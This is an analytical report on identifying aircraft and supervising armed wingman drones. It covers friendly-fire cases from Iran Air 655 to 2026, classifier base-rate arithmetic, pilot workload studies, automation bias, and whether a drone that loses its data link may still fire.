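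An airliner's transponder replies to a different, unencrypted signal with a code that air traffic controllers assign. Anyone can transmit such a code, including an attacker posing as an airliner. The code is better evidence that the aircraft is an airliner when the code, route and departure time all match a flight plan.

Radar can recognise an aircraft's type by its engine blades, but only from angles at which the beam reaches them. At long range, an infrared sensor shows only a hot dot. A receiver may pick up the other aircraft's own radar, unless a careful enemy has turned it off. At best, all three methods identify an aircraft's type, and both sides may fly the same type, as Iran and the US Navy did with the F-14 in 1988.

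Flight path and origin are useful mainly in combination with other evidence. An aircraft that climbs steadily along an airway is probably civil, but airliners run late and divert around storms, and an attacker can follow an airway too. Establishing where an aircraft came from requires tracking it continuously from take-off, and some airfields serve both airliners and fighters.

Other aircraft can fill many of these gaps. Friendly fighters report their own positions over the data link, and a surveillance aircraft may have tracked the unidentified aircraft since it took off. But a mistaken label can also spread between aircraft. If three aircraft display the same track because all three received it from one radar, a pilot may mistake it for three independent confirmations.

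No single identification method is enough, so air forces often require at least two kinds of evidence before an attack beyond visual range, one to rule out a friend and another to indicate an enemy. Software is well suited to managing this evidence because it can record which checks succeeded, which failed and how old each result is for dozens of tracks at once.

### From a label to permission to shoot

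US rules of engagement allow a pilot to attack an aircraft that commits a hostile act, such as firing a missile, or shows hostile intent, meaning the threat of an imminent attack. Once a senior authority has declared a force hostile, usually because a war has begun, a pilot may also attack that force's aircraft even if they are doing nothing threatening.

Before a declaration, the greater risk is misreading what an aircraft is doing. Afterwards, its behaviour matters less, and the decision to attack depends almost entirely on positive identification, the degree of certainty about a target that the rules require before an attack. Software that recognises aircraft types would therefore help more after a declaration than before one.

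Commanders also set a weapons-control state for air defence. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Crews could therefore fire at an unknown aircraft with a dead transponder under "free" but not under "tight", on the same evidence. A drone's software would need to know the current state, and its designers would need to let it classify a track as "unknown" as well as "friend" or "enemy".

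Programmers could write some of these rules as code, while others call for judgement.

| Rule | What software could check | What a person would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-out zones and protected air corridors | Whether the track is inside the boundary | Whether an aircraft inside a corridor is really attacking |
| Altitude and speed limits | Whether the track breaks them | Why it broke them |
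| Required identification sources | Whether each source has reported, and how recently | Whether the sources are truly separate, and what to do if they conflict |
| Weapons-control state | Which state is in force | Whether it still suits the situation |
| Hostile act | Whether the other aircraft fired something | At whom, and whether by mistake |
| Hostile intent | Closing course, radar lock, unanswered warnings | Whether the crew means to attack, is testing a reaction or never heard the warning |
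| Political context | Very little | Whether a shot now would start a larger war |

The first four rows are good candidates for automation, and software would probably apply them more consistently than a busy pilot. Hostile intent cannot be coded in the same way. A developer could write a program that reports hostile intent when an aircraft is closing fast, silent and has its radar on, but lost, curious or badly trained crews can behave the same way. Whoever chose these criteria would have made the judgement about intent months earlier, without seeing the aircraft.

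### How often a "hostile" label would be wrong

Suppose a classifier labels 98% of enemy aircraft correctly and mislabels only 2% of all others as hostile. Take 1,000 tracks, of which one in ten is an enemy:

- 100 enemy aircraft × 98% = 98 correct "hostile" labels
- 900 other aircraft × 2% = 18 wrong "hostile" labels
- 18 ÷ (98 + 18) ≈ 16% of "hostile" labels are wrong

The classifier correctly labels 98% of enemy aircraft and 98% of other aircraft, but about one in six of its "hostile" labels is wrong. Other aircraft outnumber enemies nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false labels. In general, if *p* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *d* the share of enemies that the classifier catches and *f* the share of others that it labels hostile, the share of "hostile" labels that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

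In crowded peacetime airspace, where perhaps one track in 1,000 is hostile, the same classifier would produce about 20 wrong "hostile" labels for every correct one, so about 95% of its warnings would be false. To reduce that share to 1%, engineers would have to cut the rate at which it mislabels non-hostile aircraft from one in 50 to about one in 100,000. Verifying that rate would take an enormous number of test tracks.

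The arithmetic also affects any confidence score on the pilot's screen. In a test with equal numbers of enemies and others, 98% of the classifier's "hostile" labels would be correct, so its developers might in good faith display "98% certain". Over a busy air route in peacetime, the same label would be right about one time in 20. The score is accurate only if the software has a realistic estimate of the share of nearby aircraft that are hostile, which changes with the place and the day.

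Adding a second sensor with the same error rates, and calling a track hostile only when both sensors agree, greatly reduces wrong "hostile" labels if the sensors fail independently. It helps less if, for example, three-quarters of the mislabelled aircraft have some feature that fools both. The table shows the share of "hostile" labels that would be wrong in each case.

| Hostile tracks | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Two sensors with a shared cause of error |
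|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16% | 0.4% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 4% | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 29% | 94% |

A second sensor barely helps when the same cause can make both sensors wrong, and such shared causes are common. A broken transponder makes an aircraft fail both the IFF check and any check that relies on civil transponder signals. Two classifiers trained on the same recordings may both misjudge an aircraft missing from those recordings. Two drones running the same software on the same merged track provide little more evidence than one. A rule that requires two sources should therefore specify sources that fail for different reasons, such as an infrared image and a flight-plan match.

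Two independent sensors would also miss a few more enemies, because both must identify a target as hostile. In these examples, they would catch 96% instead of 98%. During a large attack, a commander might reasonably decide not to require both to agree.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian Airbus for an F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, and headed towards the ship. It was in the air for seven minutes, and Captain Will Rogers had less than five of them to decide whether to fire.

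Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the findings in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He wrote that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had collected accurate data and that its makers had never advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type.

The machine contributed to the error through its controls and displays. The IFF console accepted replies only from a chosen band of distances, which the operator had to move by hand as the aircraft moved. He had set the band to cover the airfield, so the console may have picked up a military aircraft there. It showed a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The large display also had no simple indicator of whether a track was climbing or descending, and Crowe recommended that the Navy look into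 adding one.

The crew was responsible for the rest of the identification error. After the operator announced an F-14, one officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but no one else in the command centre questioned the label. Another sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was actually climbing. Three others supported him, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently, so all four reports may have had a shared cause of error.

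The US military had prepared the crew to shoot early. An Iraqi jet had badly damaged the frigate USS Stark the year before, and commanders had since received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for the first shot. Intelligence reports warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. The ship's first label for the airliner was "unidentified assumed hostile", given before anyone mentioned an F-14.

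Crowe argued that the F-14 mistake probably made no difference, because the crew would have treated an "assumed hostile" contact in much the same way. He was defending the captain's decision, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that his own first public account had been wrong about the airliner's speed, its altitude and whether it was inside the air corridor. Even so, his argument gives reason to doubt that better software would prevent such a disaster.

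A modern classifier with the same radar data would almost certainly have reported that the aircraft was climbing. But Crowe also listed other reasons it looked dangerous: it had left a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship, gave off no radar signals that might identify it, and did not answer warnings. A program could have confirmed all of these and proposed the airliner as a target. The evidence that it was civilian was its transponder code and its position inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, and Crowe gave both little weight because an attacker could imitate them. Whether the program proposed the airliner would have depended on how its designers had weighed that possibility.

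### The Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had more ways to check their targets than a drone's supervisor usually would. They queried the helicopters electronically, called a radar surveillance plane and flew past to look at them.

*Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by GAO, the investigative office of Congress, describes how every check failed. The electronic queries brought no usable reply. The pilots twice reported this to the surveillance plane, whose crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area but did not mention them. Each pilot then made one pass, probably too fast and too far away to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot identified them as Iraqi Hinds. His wingman could not positively identify them but did not tell him so.

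The cause of the electronic failure is less certain than the first inquiry suggested. The president of the Air Force board blamed a wrong code in the helicopters' transponders, but GAO concluded that this explanation was mistaken. Correcting the codes might therefore have left the real fault in place.

The human errors were that the pilots hurried the visual check and that neither the wingman nor the surveillance crew spoke up. Officials told GAO they saw no reason for the pilots to rush. The pilots were supposed to report unknown aircraft to a commander aboard the surveillance plane, who had the authority to stop them. About a week earlier, a senior officer had repeated that requirement after other F-15 pilots initially ignored an order to break off an intercept.

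An underlying cause was that the organisation ran Army helicopters and Air Force fighters almost as separate operations. The fighter pilots believed they were the first aircraft in the area that day. One of the later corrections was to put Black Hawk flight times on the daily flying schedule.

That last correction is the easiest to apply to drones. Software can instantly compare a track with a schedule and pass on its data automatically, but the schedule includes only flights that somebody has entered. Because the helicopters were missing from it, a drone would also have found two silent aircraft in a no-fly zone, and an image classifier might also have labeled them Hinds.

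### The Patriot shoot-downs

Of the three cases, Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence system, comes closest to software that proposes a target. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars. Days later it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crews fired at both, killing three airmen. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that campaign, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%.

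The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF then in use "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Batteries also had weak links to other air defences, so a crew often could not ask anyone whether a track was friendly. The Register (2004) reported British findings that the Tornado's IFF had failed and that the American crew lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

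The operators accepted the computer's answer because the Army had taught them to trust it. Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, traces the habit to decisions made years before. Tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and the warning did not reach the training courses, which emphasised set drills over judgement. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

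Patriot is also a real example of the base-rate problem. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, so friendly flights outnumbered targets by more than 4,000 to one. The batteries wrongly attacked two friendly aircraft, a low rate of about one per 20,000 sorties, but those attacks made up nearly a fifth of all engagements. The comparison is rough because many sorties never came near a battery and others passed several.

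The Board recommended giving operators more control over what the system does and changing the software, displays and training. Hawley adds that agreeing with the machine uncritically does not count as control. A pilot's approval of a wingman drone's target therefore adds protection only if the pilot can see evidence that the software has not already interpreted, such as the raw sensor image or a controller's separate report.

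### Friendly fire since 2024

Such errors still happen with newer equipment. Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The ship's crew believed they were shooting at anti-ship missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi forces.

The Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the data link had been dropping out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know the IFF was faulty. The lack of a friendly reply therefore looked to them like evidence about the aircraft, when it was really a sign of the ship's faulty equipment. Any software that proposes a target should report whether its IFF check is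 working, and withhold the "hostile" label if it isn't.

The investigators nevertheless blamed the captain's decision, which they called neither responsible nor prudent given everything available to him. They also found that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarised the causes as poor joint training, backup and cohesion, but left out the equipment. That summary is too narrow, since the Navy later found the IFF software fault on other ships and paid to fix it.

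The mistake also took too long to stop. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but almost five minutes passed before the officer supervising the battle gave an order to hold fire. A missile engagement between a drone and an enemy fighter could end in less than two minutes.

In March 2026, on the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", but people familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. Because everyone survived, a former pilot thought the jets had been shot from behind, probably with heat-seeking missiles that carry fairly small warheads.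 If so, a human pilot probably mistook friendly jets for enemies at fairly close range, an error that is not limited to automated systems. No investigation findings are public.

Two other cases are less certain. Ukraine lost an F-16 during a Russian missile attack in August 2024, and a Western official suggested that a Patriot had hit it. American officials later thought this unlikely, according to Euromaidan Press' *NYT* (2024). On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Investigators are considering a shot from another US fighter, Iranian fire and mechanical failure. An American official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* said that near misses between friendly forces were common there, because fighters have to get close to Iranian drones and missiles to shoot them down. Adding friendly drones would make it harder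 to identify the aircraft in that airspace.

### Encounters short of war

In peacetime, fighters regularly intercept foreign aircraft, fly close to them and sometimes lock radar onto them without intending to shoot. A wingman drone on patrol would face the same treatment, and might face it more often, since the other side would risk less by harassing an uncrewed aircraft.

US rules give commanders the right and the duty to defend their units, and a state can authorise force to protect valuable equipment. So a drone may fire in its own defence if its government's rules permit it. American forces have already armed Predator drones with Stinger missiles for this purpose, because Iraqi jets had been hunting them. In 2002, several months before the invasion of Iraq, a human operator fired a Stinger from a Predator at an Iraqi MiG.

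The argument for letting a drone shoot back at a crewed aircraft is that opponents will quickly learn if drones never do, and could then destroy them at no risk or force one down and study its software. The drone may also be the only thing between an attacker and a crewed fighter. The argument against is that the drone would kill a pilot to save a machine, possibly because it had misread a show of force. A sensible compromise for peacetime would let the drone turn away, release decoys and shoot down an incoming missile on its own, but require a person's order before it fired at a crewed aircraft. Some drones would be lost under that rule, but governments have accepted such losses before.

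In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then called them off, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had deliberately spared a crewed American patrol plane nearby. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. The United States protested, published video of the encounter and continued its drone flights.

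Wargames suggest that this restraint is more than luck. In games published in 2022, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg gave national-security professionals a crisis in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft, and varied whether it had a crew. Players who lost a drone responded with more restraint than those who lost a crewed aircraft. The players knew that nobody would die or lose an election, but the result fits the incidents of 2019 and 2023.

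The same restraint may also make clashes more frequent. If both sides believe shooting down a drone is a minor act, both will do it more readily, and one may misjudge the other's tolerance. Not every loss can be a political crisis in the current war with Iran, in which the United States had 81 aircraft destroyed or damaged by 5 October, many of them drones, according to a congressional count reported by Bickerton (2026) in *US F-16 crashes near Iran*.

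A drone incident can also spread to crewed aircraft. In February 2018 an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel, and an Israeli helicopter shot it down. Israeli jets then attacked the drone's control vehicle in Syria, and Syrian air defences brought down one of the jets. Israel then bombed a dozen Syrian and Iranian targets. People made each of these decisions and stopped the exchange within a day.

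Automated responses could leave leaders no time to stop an escalation. Suppose one side programs its drones to treat a radar lock as hostile intent, and the other programs its drones to lock on to anything that approaches within 40 kilometres. Each rule might seem reasonable to the people who wrote it, but together they turn a routine meeting into a missile launch within seconds. Neither government can see the other's rules in advance. In 2019 Trump had about a day between the loss of the drone and the planned strikes, and he changed his mind in that time.

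RAND, an American research institute, observed something similar in a wargame published in 2020 and set in a future crisis in East Asia. The speed of both sides' autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also switched systems to more autonomous settings to signal resolve, which the systems' designers might not have expected. A single game can show a possible route to war but not how likely it is. A rule requiring a human order before a drone fires at a crewed aircraft would block that route at its most dangerous point, provided the order can still reach the drone.

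## Can a fighter pilot supervise several armed drones at once?

A fighter pilot can probably direct three or four drones at once, provided the drones fly themselves and accept broad orders. Pilots have done this in simulators, though it increased their workload or worsened their own flying. It is much less certain that one pilot can properly judge several proposed targets in the minute or so before a long-range shot, and the safety of friendly and civilian aircraft depends on that judgement.

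### What supervision asks of a pilot

A pilot in a long-range fight already has to fly an aircraft, interpret a radar picture, answer radio calls and avoid enemy missiles. A pilot who is also supervising an armed drone has to know roughly where it is, what it can detect, and how much fuel and how many missiles it has left. When the drone proposes a target, the pilot has to judge the proposal and approve or refuse it. The pilot also has to notice the drone's mistakes, which is the easiest job to neglect because a drone that has misinterpreted its orders may not send any request that would draw the pilot's attention.

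At a conference on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Cropsey warned that the Air Force risks "drowning people in the data" once it has connected all its aircraft and sensors. Trevithick reports that Cropsey also said mental load is already overwhelming operators. That remark was about operators in general, most of whom have never controlled a wingman drone.

A pilot's workload depends on how many drones the pilot controls, and the Air Force has not made clear how many it now plans to assign to each. Past proposals range from three to eight drones per fighter, according to Trevithick. The leader of a crewed formation already often directs three other aircraft, but human wingmen identify aircraft for themselves, question bad orders and report what matters in a few words. A pilot leading drones has to do more of that work alone.

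In the earlier example of two sides closing at 600 metres per second, 67 seconds passed between the first track and the launch. Suppose every drone proposes a different target at the start of those 67 seconds, and the pilot deals with the proposals one at a time.

| Drones asking at once | Time per request if the pilot does nothing else | Time per request if flying takes half the pilot's time | Wait before the pilot starts on the last request, doing nothing else |
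|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 seconds | 17 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 3 | 22 seconds | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 4 | 17 seconds | 8 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 8 | 8 seconds | 4 seconds | 58 seconds |

With four drones, the two sides get 30 kilometres closer before the pilot looks at the last request. The same example allowed the pilot 20 seconds to identify one aircraft, so four separate identifications would take 80 seconds, longer than the whole window. A pilot with four drones and four unrelated targets would therefore have to rely on identifications by someone else or by the software, or give up some of the shots. Requests will often arrive together, because enemy fighters tend to fly in formations.

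### What pilots have managed in experiments

*Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance* (McMullen and Grass, 2013) measured how supervising drones affects a pilot's own flying. In an F-18 simulator, 34 military fighter aviators each followed another aircraft in close formation for three five-minute sessions. In one session they had nothing else to do. In another they also used an infrared camera pod to find a target, as fighter crews already do. In the remaining session they supervised drones on a tablet, sending some to photograph four sites, marking each site as a threat or safe, and assigning other drones to attack.

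Both extra tasks made the aviators follow farther back and at less steady distances, and supervising drones was clearly harder than using the pod. More flight hours made no detectable difference. The drone software is now very old, and close formation demands almost continuous attention, so the result probably overstates the problem for a pilot cruising well behind the drones. But a pilot dodging a missile must concentrate at least as hard as one flying in formation.

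Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020), in *Reshaping Airpower*, studied air-to-air combat using recordings of nine experienced former military pilots in a simulator. Each pilot had flown a fighter while commanding three drones against four enemy aircraft, with ten minutes to destroy the enemy before a friendly bomber arrived. Their orders to the drones ranged from "turn left" to "attack target". The team timed the pilots' tasks from the videos, scored each task for the effort it demands, and built a computer model that could replay the fight with and without drones.

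In the model, an average of 1.6 of the four enemies survived when the pilot had drones, compared with 3.8 when the pilot fought alone. Average workload was 42 with drones and 34 without, on a scale where the team treated 60 as overload. In a typical run with drones, workload passed 60 twice, both times when a radio call came in. Without drones, it peaked at 47.

The better combat result is unsurprising, since four aircraft were fighting instead of one. The radio calls are more worrying, because a controller may well use one to say that a track is friendly, and the pilot may have no attention to spare for the call that could correct a bad identification. However, the workload figures are estimates from a standard scale, not measurements of the nine pilots.

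Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory led an experiment on how pilots react when one of several drones is faulty. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that 13 experienced fighter pilots flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator with four CCAs. They had to watch the drones for errors, report odd behaviour and choose one drone to strike a ground target. One drone was unreliable in four of the scenarios.

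The pilots didn't lose trust in the other three drones. This is encouraging, because pilots who distrusted every drone after one fault would get little use from any of them. But the faulty drone significantly raised their workload, and even when a pilot spots the problem, the other drones get less supervision. Dolan does not report how many errors the pilots missed, which would be the more useful figure for armed drones.

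People can manage far more machines when each one needs little from them. IEEE Spectrum describes a DARPA-funded study in which one person managed more than 100 ground and air robots and was overloaded only 3% of the time in a particularly hard urban trial. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), whose company develops software for coordinating teams of aircraft, point out in *GURU* that workload in that study repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Both descriptions can be true. At 3%, an operator would be overloaded for 108 seconds of each hour, which is longer than the window for approving a missile shot, so when overload happens matters more than how often.

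Evidence from civil drones is similarly encouraging. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of pilots supervising the delivery company Wing's highly automated drones, reports no significant change in the pilots' overall workload. But these pilots don't have to deal with jamming or enemy fire, or decide whether to attack anyone.

Flight tests of air combat have used fewer drones per operator than the simulators. In the 2025 exercise, two fighter pilots each controlled two Valkyrie drones (Hodges, *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*). In a Lockheed Martin experiment, a controller aboard an L-39 training jet ordered two AI-flown L-29s to engage simulated fighters (TWZ, *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission*). In a demonstration hosted by the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory (2026),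 one aircraft commanded two stand-in CCAs from a tablet, and the drones patrolled, engaged virtual threats and returned to base autonomously. The F-22 pilot in October 2026 controlled only one drone.

These flights are good evidence that one person can send orders to two drones and have them carried out. The evidence for three or four comes from simulators, where no lives are at risk. This weakness is common in research on people working with autonomous machines. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that most of the 76 studies it covered took place in laboratories.

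### When the software gives bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had learned to trust their computer's labels, and a pilot who receives target proposals from four drones could develop the same habit.

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested a similar situation. They put 14 experienced military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator, with four CCAs to command from a tablet. Over four missions, the participants attacked enemy air defences. Scielzo and Lin work for the American arm of CAE, which makes military simulators and paid for the study.

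In each mission the drones combined their sensor data on five tracks, some real targets and some decoys. The tablet displayed a confidence score for each track. The experimenters told participants to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack, but made some of the scores misleading. Participants who doubted a score could open the data from each drone and check it.

They identified targets significantly less accurately in the missions where the scores were mostly or initially wrong, even though they became suspicious and followed the advice less often. Their average trust in the system was 2.4 on a five-point scale in those missions, compared with 3.8 in the others.

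In the experiment, participants saw whether they had been right after each decision, so they could quickly learn that the system was unreliable. A pilot fighting beyond visual range may get no such feedback, or may get it only after shooting down the wrong aircraft.

Trust also depended mostly on how accurate the scores were at the start of a mission, and didn't change significantly when their accuracy changed later. A pilot could therefore keep trusting a drone that identified its first few targets correctly, even after the enemy had begun to deceive its sensors.

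Workload may make the problem worse. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 active-duty military aviators do several cockpit-style tasks at once on a computer, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to use the automation when their workload was higher. Using it improved their scores but did not reduce the workload they reported. The trust they expressed in questionnaires did not predict how much they used it, so an air force can't find out whether its pilots rely too heavily on drones simply by asking them.

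Following a prompt to switch on an aid is different from accepting a target, and these tasks involved no weapons. Scielzo and Lin also found the opposite pattern in one of their missions, where participants who reported higher workload followed the advice less and identified targets less accurately. Rejecting the advice may have caused the higher workload, because someone who rejects a recommendation has to open the sensor data and work out the answer. Accepting the proposal is usually the easiest option for a busy pilot. Lyons' pilots also reported lower workload when they trusted the drones more.

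### Ways to lighten the load

Air Force officers mostly talk about giving drones broader orders. In the Air & Space Forces Association panel discussion *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, then commander of the Experimental Operations Unit, called the mental burden of managing other aircraft "quite high". He expected it to fall as the software improves.

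Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who managed the programme, said that pilots at first wanted the control screen to show every detail and wanted to control everything the drones did. After watching the software perform a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave it short instructions, which he likened to "plays" in team sports.

A pilot who calls a play such as "attack that aircraft" hands over only the flying and the timing, while one who calls "clear the sky to the north" also hands over the choice of targets. Broad orders may also save less effort than they seem to. Andrews and colleagues scored giving a broad order at 6.6 points of effort, giving a detailed one at 7.3, and deciding whether to override a drone at 11.2. A pilot can give fewer orders if they are broad, but still has to judge how the drones carry them out. Chen and colleagues note that frequent automatic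 replanning raises the operator's workload, presumably because the operator has to understand each new plan.

A pilot who approves a plan instead of each shot has fewer decisions to make. The software might propose that two drones attack the left-hand pair of an enemy formation and two attack the right-hand pair. The pilot could then spend most of the 67 seconds deciding whether the formation is really hostile, instead of hurrying through four approvals.

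However, the pilot no longer gets a final check before each launch. One mistake can also do more damage, since four drones with two missiles each could fire eight missiles on a single approval. The pilot should at least be able to remove one aircraft from the plan without cancelling the rest.

A second crew member in the back seat of an F-15E could supervise the drones, which would reduce the pilot's workload without handing more of the decision to software. The F-22 and the F-35, however, have only one seat. McMullen and Grass mention that the move from two-seat to single-seat fighters was meant to save money and risk fewer lives, so bringing back the second seat would give up some of those benefits.

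Putting the controller in another aircraft is easier to arrange, and the Australian missile shot of December 2025 was done this way. Jensen expects "potentially dozens" of people to deal with a single drone during a day. With a controller in another aircraft, the fighter pilot knows less about what the nearby drones are about to do, and the controller may not see what the pilot sees. Each may also assume that the other has checked the target, a failure similar to the one between the fighter pilots and the radar crew over Iraq in 1994.

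Another remedy is to interrupt the pilot only when something needs attention. Task & Purpose's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots to command* describes a demonstration cockpit from Collins Aerospace for pilots with half a dozen or more wingmen. The cockpit warns them of threats with a buzz, a signal on the control panel and another in front of their eyes.

Alerts work for incoming missiles, which software can recognise as a danger, but not for misidentification. If the software labels an airliner "hostile" with high confidence, it raises no alert, and the pilot sees an ordinary request. A pilot who checks only the cases that the software flags loses the chance to catch errors it can't detect.

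Software could also fly the pilot's own jet, as Helsing's did in the Gripen trials. The pilot alone would still decide whether to attack, but would have one more autonomous aircraft to monitor. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) concerns pilots' need to divide their attention between monitoring the software that flies their aircraft and doing their other work.

### The argument for speed

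Supporters of more delegation argue that the pilot becomes a bottleneck, because software can propose targets for eight drones at once but a pilot considers them one at a time. If four drones wait for separate approvals of 17 seconds each, they fire one after another over most of a minute. The enemy can then deal with each drone separately, and the air force loses much of the benefit of having four together. The two sides also get 6 kilometres closer every ten seconds, and an enemy whose drones need no approval could use the delay to fire first.

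Cropsey made a version of this argument in December, when he said that winning depends on "decision velocity", meaning making faster and better decisions than the enemy. But he also tells his team that "speed kills, wear a seatbelt", and said he did not want speed for its own sake.

The main reply is that people can exercise much of their judgement before the fight. Commanders have hours on the ground to decide where drones may go, what evidence counts as positive identification, which targets matter most and how the drones should divide up a formation. Jensen said that if his unit can't give the drones their requirements and constraints during mission planning, the whole concept fails. These decisions take no time in the air, and commanders can consult lawyers, intelligence officers and one another when making them.

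However, some judgements have to be made during the fight, either by a person or by the software. A commander can decide in the morning that enemy bombers are the priority, but can't decide then whether a particular track that appears in the afternoon is a bomber.

The drones could also give the pilot more time, because they fly ahead of the fighter and their sensors may find the enemy sooner. If the first track came at 150 kilometres instead of 100, the pilot would have 150 seconds before a 60-kilometre shot instead of 67. With four requests, the pilot could spend about 37 seconds on each, enough for a 20-second identification and some thought. Enemy stealth or jamming could take that advantage away.

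It is also unclear how much requiring a pilot's approval reduces the drones' effectiveness in combat. Pilots in Andrews and colleagues' model did much better with supervised drones than with none, but the model did not include unsupervised drones. Speed matters most when missiles are already in the air, and least in the peacetime encounters discussed earlier.

### When approval is a formality

For an approval to be a real decision, the pilot needs time, information and a practical ability to refuse.

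The pilot needs enough time to decide on each target after dealing with flying and the other drones. If a drone's request to fire expires when the pilot doesn't answer, the decision stays with the pilot, but if the drone fires after ten seconds without an answer, the pilot has only a veto and may be too busy to use it.

The Patriot cases suggest that the information has to include evidence the software has not already interpreted. Making that evidence available isn't enough, since Scielzo and Lin's participants could open the sensor data and still did worse when the scores were wrong. Designers should put conflicting evidence next to the "approve" button, where the pilot will see it without searching.

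Refusing a request should take no longer than approving it, and the same request shouldn't reappear a few seconds later. Pilots will also learn to approve requests if their squadron makes them explain every refusal afterwards but never an approval.

To test whether its pilots are really deciding, an air force could insert wrong proposals into simulator missions and count how many the pilots refuse. The imaginary classifier discussed earlier correctly labelled 98 enemy aircraft "hostile" and wrongly gave 18 others the same label, so 16% of its "hostile" labels were wrong. If pilots approve attacks on 96 of the 98 enemies and 16 of the 18 others, 14% of the approved attacks are on the wrong aircraft, which is hardly better than the software alone. If they approve attacks on the same 96 enemies but only four of the others, the figure falls to 4%.

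Pilots who catch most errors when supervising two drones might catch very few when supervising eight. So the Air Force should set the number of drones per pilot by how many wrong targets its pilots reject under pressure, rather than by how many drones they can keep in the air.

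## What should an armed drone do when its data link fails?

An armed drone that loses its data link should finish an attack only if a person recently approved it and the targets are still the same aircraft. Otherwise it should hold its fire and keep searching or drawing enemy fire until the link returns. This rule lets an enemy prevent some shots by jamming, but looser orders would leave the drone to identify aircraft on its own when it has lost much of the information it needs.

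### Why links fail

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the link uses. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a drone becomes easier to jam as it flies away from its fighter and towards the jammer. Suppose the pilot and an enemy jammer transmit with equal power. When the drone is 60 kilometres from the pilot and 120 from the jammer, the pilot's signal arrives four times as strong as the noise. If it then flies forward to 120 kilometres from the pilot and 60 from the jammer, the noise is four times as strong as the signal. Military radios can work through some noise, for example by hopping between frequencies, but the drone's move still cuts the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of 16.

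Jamming affects the receiver, so a link can fail in one direction and still work in the other. A jammer near the drone may block the pilot's orders while the drone's reports still reach the fighter. The pilot could then watch the drone line up a bad shot and be unable to stop it.

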